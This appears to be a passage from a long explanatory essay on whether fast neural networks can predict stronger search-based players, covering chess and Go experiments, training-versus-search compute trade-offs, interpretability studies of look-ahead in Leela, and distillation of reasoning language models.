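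The Go results are clearer because the full experiment covered both amateurs and professionals. Adding evaluations from a KataGo search made almost no difference when predicting strong amateurs' moves, but it cut the error by 1.8 per cent for professionals playing in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2 per cent for professionals in 2025. The 2014 and 2015 professionals could not have been repeating moves learned from superhuman programs, because none were available to study.

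Engine moves are harder to exclude in chess. Declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the data rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Any undetected engine users would be unusually easy for Stockfish to predict. Only 105 players remained in the top group, so a few such accounts could affect the result, although 91 per cent of the players individually became easier to predict.

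Search helped here, although it had hurt Maia, partly because the players were much stronger and partly because the method was different. With Maia, the search's move replaced the network's prediction, while Carlson's second network learned how much weight to give the search and could give it none.

These experiments give the learning reading some support. A quick predictor of very strong players' moves was missing something that a search could supply. The combined system, rated about 3009 on Badanin's scale, also plays far better than Maia-3 alone. But the extra competence came from Stockfish, which is much stronger than the people whose moves it helped to predict, so we can't infer how much competence the task requires. Carlson also didn't rule out that a larger network could learn the same corrections without search.

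### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

The widest gap between accuracy and strength comes from a control experiment by Miłosz and colleagues. They trained Leela-CF for 2,000 further steps on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, excluding those used for testing. Its success rate rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent on 100,000 test puzzles, nearly halving its failures, and from 60.0 to 68.0 per cent on 20,000 hard puzzles.

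The same training made the network about 258 Elo points weaker. In 1,000 games against the original network, both playing without search, the trained network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730, a score of 22 per cent.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the training positions, which came from a fixed collection of puzzles instead of the network's own games. A puzzle always has something to find, usually a single winning move, but most positions in a game don't. A network trained only on puzzles for a while might start playing as if there were a winning move when there isn't one, though this is a guess about the mechanism.

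Tuning could easily do more harm than good, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 4 of a player's 40 moves in a game come in puzzle-like positions, where a mistake loses half a point, and tuning raises accuracy there from 94 to 97 per cent. The player gains 4 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.06 points a game. If each of the other 36 moves becomes worse by 0.01 points, it loses 0.36. Against its former self, it would then score 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.36 = 0.20 points a game, close to what the tuned network actually scored.

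The main experiments, in which Leela-CF trained by playing itself, showed the same split in milder form. All eight versions improved on the puzzles, by 0.15 to 1.05 percentage points, but their ratings ranged from 6 points below the original to 17 above. The version with the highest puzzle score was rated 6 points below the original, a difference within the margin of error. It was trained with a small reward for spreading its probability over all legal moves. Another version, trained with a much larger reward of this kind, still solved 83 per cent of a 10,000-puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

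A puzzle's solution is the move a much stronger player would make, so the tuned network did become better at predicting a stronger player in positions selected as puzzles. The copying argument requires correct predictions in the positions that come up in the copier's own games, so the result is compatible with the ability reading. Like the Nakamura copy, it shows that a network can get better at predicting a stronger player's moves while playing worse, though here the loss of strength was far larger.

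### Predicting an opponent in order to beat it

A program may also use a good predictor of a strong player for something other than copying. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. When the adversary searched, it chose its own moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network.

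The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, but it lost easily to human amateurs. It had learned to lead KataGo into specific blunders, such as failing to protect a large ring-shaped group of stones that was about to be captured. These tricks were little use against people who could see what was happening.

This result is compatible with the ability reading, which is about what a predictor could do, even though a player that amateurs can beat was able to predict a superhuman one. The adversary could also have used KataGo's network to choose its own moves. It would then have been about as strong as the network without search, which is far better than most amateurs. Its training never rewarded this, because copying KataGo is a poor way to win 97% of games against it. Its predictions were also inexact, since KataGo's search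 often improves on its network's first choice.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because the formula always makes the higher-rated player the favourite. Vinge's Principle also assumes that we can say which agent is more capable, but for KataGo and the adversary the answer depends on whom they are playing.

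### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's moves

People, too, can learn to predict a stronger program. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that human players might not know. A concept here is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that influences its choice of move. The researchers kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, because people might then be able to learn them too.

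Four grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then chose moves in new positions built around the same concepts. All four picked AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

This case fits the principle, since a weaker player is learning to anticipate a stronger one. It is also close to the learning reading, because the grandmasters were looking for the best move, not guessing what a machine would do. If AlphaZero's move was the best, agreeing with it more often meant playing those positions better. But the study measured agreement in selected positions, not results in games, so it can't show whether the grandmasters became stronger players. We shouldn't assume they did, because the puzzle-tuned network gained accuracy on selected positions and still lost 258 points.

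## What the prediction costs in training and in play

A policy network needs far less computation to choose a move than the search it predicts, but it must first be trained, which also takes computation. Computer scientists call this amortization, borrowing the accounting term for spreading an early expense over many later uses. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term for algorithms that do a lot of computation in advance to answer many later questions about probabilities quickly.

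Gershman and Goodman (2014) applied the idea to human thought in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Most standard inference algorithms keep no record of past work, so they take as long to answer a question the second time as the first. People seem to reuse their earlier reasoning. In one experiment, volunteers judged whether officers in a small military hierarchy had defected, given what they knew about other officers. They answered a complicated question faster, relative to a comparable one, if they had already answered a simpler question that formed part of it.

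Those volunteers could reuse an earlier answer as it stood. A policy network rarely can, so it has to generalise from a large set of solved examples. Beren Millidge, in a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this amortized optimization. Direct optimization works out each answer from scratch, as tree search does. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best move, whereas an amortized one only gets closer to what its training examples imply. (A commenter objected that a network trained in this way might still do some direct optimization of its own.)

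Prediction therefore requires more than the compute used to choose each move. Someone must also have access to the planner, run it to produce training targets, and fit the network to them.

### Computation per move

AlphaGo Zero's network uses one evaluation per move, while its training search used about 1,600. The saving in running time can be much smaller than that ratio. Ruoss and colleagues timed their tournament players on 1,000 opening positions, and the table gives the average milliseconds per move.

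| Player | Policy network only | Highest value among legal moves | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.5 | 127.1 | 293.1 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 4.3 | 116.8 | 116.1 (400 simulations) |
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | – | 57.1 | 1,525.3 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

A search with 400 simulations took only 65 times as long as a single evaluation for AlphaZero, and 27 times as long for Leela. One likely reason is that the chips can evaluate several positions at once. AlphaGo Zero's search, for example, sent positions to its network in batches of eight. These ratios are rough because the times varied a lot from position to position.

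Leela's value player took as long as the 400-simulation search, which was rated 440 points higher. Ruoss and colleagues ran the value networks on one legal move at a time, and evaluating the moves together would presumably have been faster.

Counts of arithmetic operations don't depend on these implementation details. According to Monroe and colleagues, Leela-CF's policy needs 7.6 billion operations to choose a move. The largest ChessBench network, which is the weaker player, needs 427 billion, or 56 times as many, even assuming only 20 legal moves per position. A search that evaluated 600 positions with Leela-CF would need about 4.6 trillion operations.

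### Producing the targets

For ChessBench, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves. A single copy of the engine would need about 8,864 days, or more than 24 years, to do this, while a thousand copies could do it in nine days.

A policy network needs only the best move in each position as its target. Ruoss and colleagues found that move by rating every legal one, so the 530 million best-move labels took the same 8,864 days to compute. Rating only the positions themselves, at 50 milliseconds each, takes about 307 days.

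Giving Stockfish more time to produce the training targets would have taken more compute and gained little. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues gave it 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05. The network then matched Stockfish's choice in 63.0 per cent of positions, up from 62.2, but solved slightly fewer puzzles.

AlphaGo Zero's targets came from the 29 million games of its longer run. An average of 200 moves a game seems a reasonable estimate, since the program resigned most of the games it was clearly losing and Silver and colleagues stopped any game that reached 722 moves. At that length, the program chose 5.8 billion moves by search and made up to 9.3 trillion evaluations. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so running them one at a time would have taken more than 73 years. To finish in forty days, the program had to run about 670 searches at once.

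The run had 3.1 million training steps, and a 400-game test after every 1,000 of them added about 1.2 million games, or another 4 per cent.

### Fitting the network

Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's weights took roughly one five-hundredth as much computation as the searches. Each of the 3.1 million training steps used 2,048 positions, which makes about 6.3 billion examples. As a rule of thumb, training on one example takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight. Adjusting the weights therefore took about as much computation as 19 billion evaluations.

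Monroe and colleagues also report that generating the games takes by far the most computation of any part of AlphaZero's method. They avoided this step by reusing games that Leela had played during a training run in 2024. They could then train each of their small networks, which have about 4 million parameters or fewer, in roughly four days on a single graphics processor. Their early tests suggested that games from searches guided by different kinds of network were equally useful for training, provided the searches were strong. One set of games can therefore serve many networks, which spreads the computation needed to generate it across all of them.

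Predicting people takes even less compute, because the players have already chosen their moves and Lichess publishes the games. Training Maia-3 took about a week on eight graphics processors.

With a fast teacher such as Stockfish, fitting probably makes up a larger share of the total. Ruoss and colleagues trained each of their large networks on 128 of Google's specialised chips, for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples. By the same rule of thumb, that took as much computation as about 123 billion evaluations, enough for the finished network to choose about 4 billion moves.

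### When the training pays for itself

Suppose a search makes $k$ evaluations in each of $N$ training positions. The targets then cost $Nk$ evaluations. Afterwards the network plays $M$ moves with one evaluation each, where the search would have used $k$, and so saves $M(k-1)$. The saving equals the cost of the targets when

$$M = \frac{Nk}{k-1}.$$

If $k$ is 1,600, $k/(k-1)$ is 1.0006, so $M$ is almost equal to $N$. The network has saved as much compute as its training targets required once it has played about as many moves as the search made to train it. The length of the search hardly matters, because a longer search increases the compute needed for the targets and the compute saved per move in the same proportion.

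For AlphaGo Zero, the break-even point is about 29 million complete games, regardless of their length, with the network playing both sides. That is about 5.8 billion moves if games last 200 moves on average. Fitting the network adds only 12 million moves. A program on a busy game server might eventually play that many games, but one built for a few championship matches never would.

This calculation understates the benefit of using AlphaGo Zero's network without search, because the 29 million games that trained the network also strengthened the search, which relies on it. Anyone who already has AlphaGo Zero saves about 1,599 evaluations per move by switching the search off, with no further training to offset.

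The formula suits Stockfish better, because Stockfish was a strong player before anyone trained a network to predict it. Stockfish spent an average of 1.44 seconds evaluating the legal moves in each ChessBench position, and the largest network takes about 0.06 seconds to choose a move. After about 550 million moves, the network would have saved as much time as Stockfish spent producing its training targets. This estimate treats a second on Stockfish's processor as equal to a second on the network's chip, so the real number of moves is probably higher.

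The formula also overstates the savings by assuming that the network replaces the full search. In chess and Go the network is still weaker than the full search, and anyone content with weaker play could have given the engine less time instead. The network should therefore be compared with the shortest search that plays as well as it does. Suppose a network learned from a fixed engine that made 1,600 evaluations a move, but 100 evaluations would match the network's strength. The network then saves only 99 evaluations a move, and breaks even after about $16N$ moves instead of $N$.

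### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search without losing strength. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Every search during training used a tree of 64 nodes, or positions. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks and rated them from about 700 million games. The best also played against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and were competitive with it.

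In the main experiment, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation until it levelled off near perfect play. A program needed about twice its opponent's computation to win two thirds of their games. Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple contest has the same property. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the computation wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones speculates that more computation in Hex might give a program a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

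Jones then took networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search in play from 1 to 512 nodes. Many combinations of training and search gave the same strength. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed only about one fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, down to a minimum of one node, where the network plays alone.

Since 15 is about $10^{1.18}$, multiplying the training by $x$ allows us to divide the search by about $x^{1.18}$. To remove a 64-node search entirely, the training must grow by a factor of

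$$64^{1/1.18} \approx 34.$$

Suppose the original run searched $N$ positions with 64 evaluations each, and the network stays the same size. The longer run uses another $33 \times 64N$ evaluations and saves 63 on every move. The savings therefore offset the extra evaluations after about $34N$ moves, close to the number of positions in the longer run. The earlier rule still holds when the players are equally strong, but the training run has to be 34 times as long.

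Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that one kind of computation could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in all the positions that might arise. Extra training is therefore worthwhile for a program that will play a great many moves, but not for one that needs a single answer.

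Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search on an easy game. On a 9×9 board, a network with about 500,000 parameters can learn to play perfectly when combined with a 64-node search, and the fastest training run took under three hours on one graphics processor. When perfect play is within reach, a player that searches soon has no room left to improve, and a network with enough training can catch up. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was still far weaker than the network with search after forty days of training. By Jones's formula, replacing a search of 1,600 evaluations would take about 530 times as much training, but the data can't establish whether the formula holds for longer searches or harder games.

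Later work supports the regularities behind the exchange rate but does not measure the rate again. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) re-analysed Jones's results for a network with two layers of 128 neurons, where the training was fixed and only the length of the search in play varied. A fitted curve accurately predicted results outside the range it was fitted to. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago grows with training computation much as it does in Hex. They also found a regular relationship between strength and network size, so the best size for a given amount of training computation can be chosen in advance.

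### What complexity theory rules out

Mathematicians have proved that perfect play in chess and Go, generalized to boards of any size, takes a lot of computation, which might seem to support the resource reading. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that deciding who wins a position in generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson showed the same for Go in 1983, under the basic rule against immediate repetition. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if a computer can solve it in time that grows exponentially with its size and no problem solvable in such time is essentially harder. So no program can judge every position correctly in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's width.

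These theorems limit exact predictors of a perfect player as the board grows. They imply nothing about ordinary chess on 64 squares, which has a finite number of positions. A table could in principle list the perfect move for each position, though nobody could build or store it.

The theorems also don't apply to predicting a search with a fixed budget. A search with 1,600 evaluations is not a perfect player, and it takes longer on a larger board mainly because each evaluation takes longer. Anyone can predict it exactly by running it. The resource reading concerns whether a predictor could do the same with one evaluation instead of 1,600. That is a constant-factor difference, which doesn't affect whether a problem belongs to a complexity class such as EXPTIME.

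Even for perfect play, the theorems limit the total time, including training. They don't rule out that an exponentially long training run could produce, for each size of board, a fairly small network that played perfectly and quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such networks exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

In Jones's experiments, the training computation needed for perfect play in Hex grew about sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider, which amounts to a nearly 120,000-fold increase from 3×3 to 9×9. The experiments covered seven board sizes, so the pattern may not continue indefinitely, but if it did, training would soon require a prohibitive amount of computation.

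### Access to the planner

All these estimates assume that whoever trains the network can run the planner as often as their computing resources allow. This is true for Stockfish, which is free and which anyone can run on any position. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong planner and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that planner. Millidge similarly writes in the Conjecture post that the main difficulty of amortized optimization is obtaining a set of solved examples. A chess search needs only the rules and enough computation, but a network that learns from examples has to be trained on millions of games.

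AlphaGo Zero had no outside planner to learn from, so it learned from its own search, which needed the exact rules of Go to simulate play. Neither approach is available in a field that lacks both a strong planner and a reliable way to simulate the results of an action.

A spectator who wanted to predict Deep Blue in 1997 had far less data than Ruoss and colleagues. Deep Blue played twelve games in its two matches against Kasparov. At 40 moves a game, that gives 480 examples of its choices, and ChessBench has about a million times as many positions. A network trained on other strong players' games would often have predicted Deep Blue's move, because strong players often agree on the best move. But the spectator would have had few examples from which to learn where Deep Blue's choices differed from theirs.

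A planner that doesn't exist yet is even harder to predict, because the training targets come from running it. AlphaGo Zero's training has this problem too. The search that supplied targets on the fortieth day did not exist on the first, so nobody could have collected them in advance.

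## Whether the network plans when it predicts

A policy network could learn to match a search's moves in two ways. It could learn to recognise the kinds of position in which the search tends to choose a certain move, or it could learn to do some lookahead of its own within a single pass. Either would reproduce the search's choices, which is all the copying argument requires, but only the second would also reproduce part of the search process.

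Whether the network plans or relies on shortcuts affects where its predictions will fail. A tree search works from the rules, so it can find a checkmate in a position unlike any seen before. A network that had learned a similar procedure should also manage this, within the limits of its depth. A network that relied on shortcuts would match the search only where the shortcuts hold. Neither answer supports the resource reading, because the network does the same amount of computation per move in both cases. The answer matters more for the learning reading, which doesn't specify what sort of competence the network acquires.

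Leela-CF solves fewer of the longer forced mates. This could be because it plans only to a limited depth, or because longer combinations are more varied and so harder to learn as patterns. To tell which, researchers have examined the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

Leela's design makes this easier than usual. Its transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in every layer. A layer's attention heads copy information from one square to another, and then a feed-forward step processes each square on its own. The score of a move depends only on the final numbers at two squares, the one where the piece starts and the one where it lands. Researchers can therefore ask what information a particular square holds at a particular layer. They have several ways to do this:

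- A *probe* is a small separate model that learns to guess some fact from the network's internal numbers. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that AlphaZero represents possession of both bishops most clearly in its middle to late layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may make no use of it.
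- *Activation patching* tests for use. The researcher runs the network on a slightly altered position, then on the original, and in the second run replaces the numbers at one square in one layer with those from the first. If the output changes a lot, the network was using those numbers. *Ablation* is a cruder version that sets the numbers to zero.
- The *logit lens* skips the remaining layers and sends the numbers from an intermediate layer straight to the output stage. The result is the policy that the network would have if it stopped there.

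### Finding a future move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela network. In one test position, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The checkmate is the third move, because they count each side's moves separately. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move to h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

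Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected hard ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a far smaller network gave a probability above 10 per cent to one of the solver's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

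For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They looked for changes that made the winning move bad by Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network's output. Patching with these positions should therefore pick out what Leela had learned that the small network had not.

They measured the effects in log odds, which for a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Patching the third-move square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A move at 50 per cent has log odds of 0, so a drop of that size would take it to

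$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13.$$

Apart from the altered square and the first-move square, which were bound to matter, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the knight example, patching has the largest effect at the altered square in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information from h4 to g6. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such connections. Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that would make the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would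 land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do after it lands.

Their probe compares the numbers at each square with those at the first-move square. If $h_y$ is the list of numbers at square $y$, and $t_1$ is the first-move square, the probe gives $y$ the following probability of being the third-move square:

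$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(h_y^{\top} W h_{t_1})}{\sum_x \exp(h_x^{\top} W h_{t_1})}.$$

Training the probe adjusts only the matrix $W$. The probe was right on 92 per cent of the held-out puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right on 15 per cent, so most of the information must come from what Leela had learned.

The network therefore contains and uses information about a future move, at least in these puzzles, but the puzzles are an unusual selection. In 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the puzzles before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17 per cent, where cutting the connection in layer 12 mattered even less than cutting all the head's other connections. The experiments also provide little evidence about how the network chooses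 an ordinary move, since Jenner and colleagues deliberately left out positions that a weak network could handle.

### Planning or longer patterns

A strong player may recognise a pattern several moves long, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check, without working anything out, and a network might do the same. Patching h4 would disrupt this recognition too, because the pattern works only if the rook can safely use that square. Planning would be a better explanation if the same mechanism worked for different numbers of moves ahead and could compare different lines of play.

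Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same Leela network for both. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is type 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In the rook ending described earlier, all three moves land on d8 (type 111), so patching that square can't separate the third move from the first. The layer-12 head mattered most in type 112 puzzles, while patching any single head did not strongly affect the results for types 122 and 123.

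In longer puzzles, patching the fifth-move square usually had some effect, though its size depended on the type of puzzle. Patching the seventh-move square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The network therefore seems to look ahead to about the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth.

When the pattern 112 occurred later in a line, the layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth-move square. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths, which would be unnecessary if it had memorised each combination separately. But the mechanism is quite specialised. It responds to captures on a shared square, and more strongly if the line ends in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

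Cruz's probes could identify the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect, so there is no clear sign that the network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move. They suggest that the opponent's best reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it from the network doesn't make the first move look any worse.

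To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves and had a clear continuation for both. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the choice depended on where each line leads. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution, and some types had as few as 36 examples.

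Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, compared candidate moves in another Leela network, BT4. They approximated every layer with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the squares a player's own bishop can reach. For the two most probable moves in each position, they listed the 100 features that influenced each move most. Of all the features on either list, 7 per cent, or about 13, were on both. In positions where one move was far more probable than the other, only 1.6 per cent were on both.

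BT4 therefore seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel. This may be due more to its design than to anything like search, because the output stage computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares. In Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, the results for one move affect how many simulations the others get. So even if the look-ahead in these networks counts as planning, it reproduces only a small part of the search. The experiments show the network using one or two lines, up to about seven moves deep, while the search evaluates hundreds of positions and averages the results.

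### Winning moves that disappear before the output

A network can find a winning move in its middle layers and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Using similar filters to Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer has the right solution but the final output is wrong. In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was lost only at the feed-forward step of the last layer.

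The look-ahead seems to work in these positions. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The solutions were mostly violent, with 87 per cent involving a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move in 68 per cent of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they used the formulas for threats and king safety from an old version of Stockfish to calculate which change to the network's internal numbers would make it favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the numbers in the opposite direction in the second-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously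 missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Shifting the numbers in random directions helped far less.

The change fixed 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the network's 1,140 original failures were forgotten puzzles. The second percentage suggests that the change did more than uncover hidden solutions. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or checks, so a push towards aggression should help with puzzles in general. It might not help in games, since Leela-CF got better at puzzles and much worse at chess when Miłosz and colleagues trained it on puzzle solutions.

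In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's final output was a bad prediction of the search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets to test another possible explanation, that the network prefers the safe move because the search does. The search gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In 77.5 per cent of these puzzles, the policy one layer earlier was closer to the search's policy than the final output was.

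Removing the last layer would still make the network much weaker. In the tournament between layers described earlier, the complete network had a rating of 2268 and the policy one layer back only 1670, so the last layer's changes must be right far more often than wrong. A preference for safety looks like one of the shortcuts described above, because it matches the search in most positions but fails in some where a sacrifice wins.

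Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, in a position where White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. BT4 still had relevant information about the mate. One of its features marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues switched this feature on at h7, as if Black's rook were guarding the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent.

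The error came from a feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which played no part in the mate. Switching that feature off raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues think that BT4 was giving too much weight to defence. This is a single position, and their features only approximate the network's computation. A tree search would soon correct such an error, because a simulation that tries the queen's capture reaches the end of the game.

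### Positions unlike the training games

If a network has learned only shortcuts, its agreement with its teacher should fall in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on the best-move labels from ChessBench, after removing every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They also let the network output illegal moves, to test whether it followed the rules separately from how good its moves were.

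| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Matches Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

Legal play carried over much better than the choice of moves. On puzzles of the removed kinds, the network made only four illegal moves in 1,000 positions, each time by moving a piece shielding its own king from check. It also matched Stockfish almost as often as on ordinary puzzles. Because a puzzle usually has only one good move, this agreement is the best evidence here for something more general than memorised positions.

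The low figures for matching Stockfish are harder to interpret. Many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, which could explain the low figure for the Fischer random positions, where the network's choice was among Stockfish's top five 66 per cent of the time. It doesn't explain the figure for the positions full of knights, where the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14 per cent of the time.

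Full games avoid this problem, since only the result counts. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Fischer random chess. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all, it finished last against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which can play chess variants, but won 76 of its 500 games. On Lichess, however, its ratings for ordinary and Fischer random chess were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on memorised openings and so lose some strength in Fischer random chess, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

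These losses of strength fit the idea that the network uses shortcuts, but they don't rule out internal planning, because a network that plans will still play badly if it misjudges the positions it foresees. In Horde, the network had also trained for the wrong goal, since White has no king for Black to checkmate. Playing legal moves is equally weak evidence for planning, because a network can learn how a knight moves without looking ahead. A more direct test would be to repeat the probing and patching experiments on positions absent from the training data or on chess with slightly different rules, which Cruz proposes as future work.

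## Language models trained on the results of longer reasoning

Language models also have a slow way and a fast way to reach an answer. They write text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each token takes one pass through the network. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, before its answer. Every token it writes becomes input to later passes, so a long trace lets the model do much more computation before it answers, as hundreds of simulations do for AlphaZero.

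The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect for its model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 366 problems from mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8 per cent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes no separate reasoning trace, solved 24.7 per cent with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of many short answers doesn't close this gap. With 64 answers per problem, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Newer models let users choose the amount of reasoning. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning tests rises from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent when it writes about 2.5 times as many tokens.

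Researchers use "distillation" for two ways of training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that reasons at length. The student can learn to write the teacher's reasoning trace as well as its answer, so that it also reasons at length. Or it can learn to give the answer without the trace. Only the second kind of student is comparable to a policy network, which outputs a move without a record of the search.

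### Copying the whole trace

DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models to reproduce them. For comparison, it also trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 |
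|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The student got much closer to R1 by imitating it than by practising on its own. Mistral found a smaller advantage for imitation. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), its distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 per cent, while the version trained by reinforcement learning averaged 58.9 per cent.

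The results also depend on how well each method is carried out. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The better of the two trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while the other, trained on easier questions, averaged 85.1. The model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4. These tests are easier than AIME, so the better models had little room to differ.

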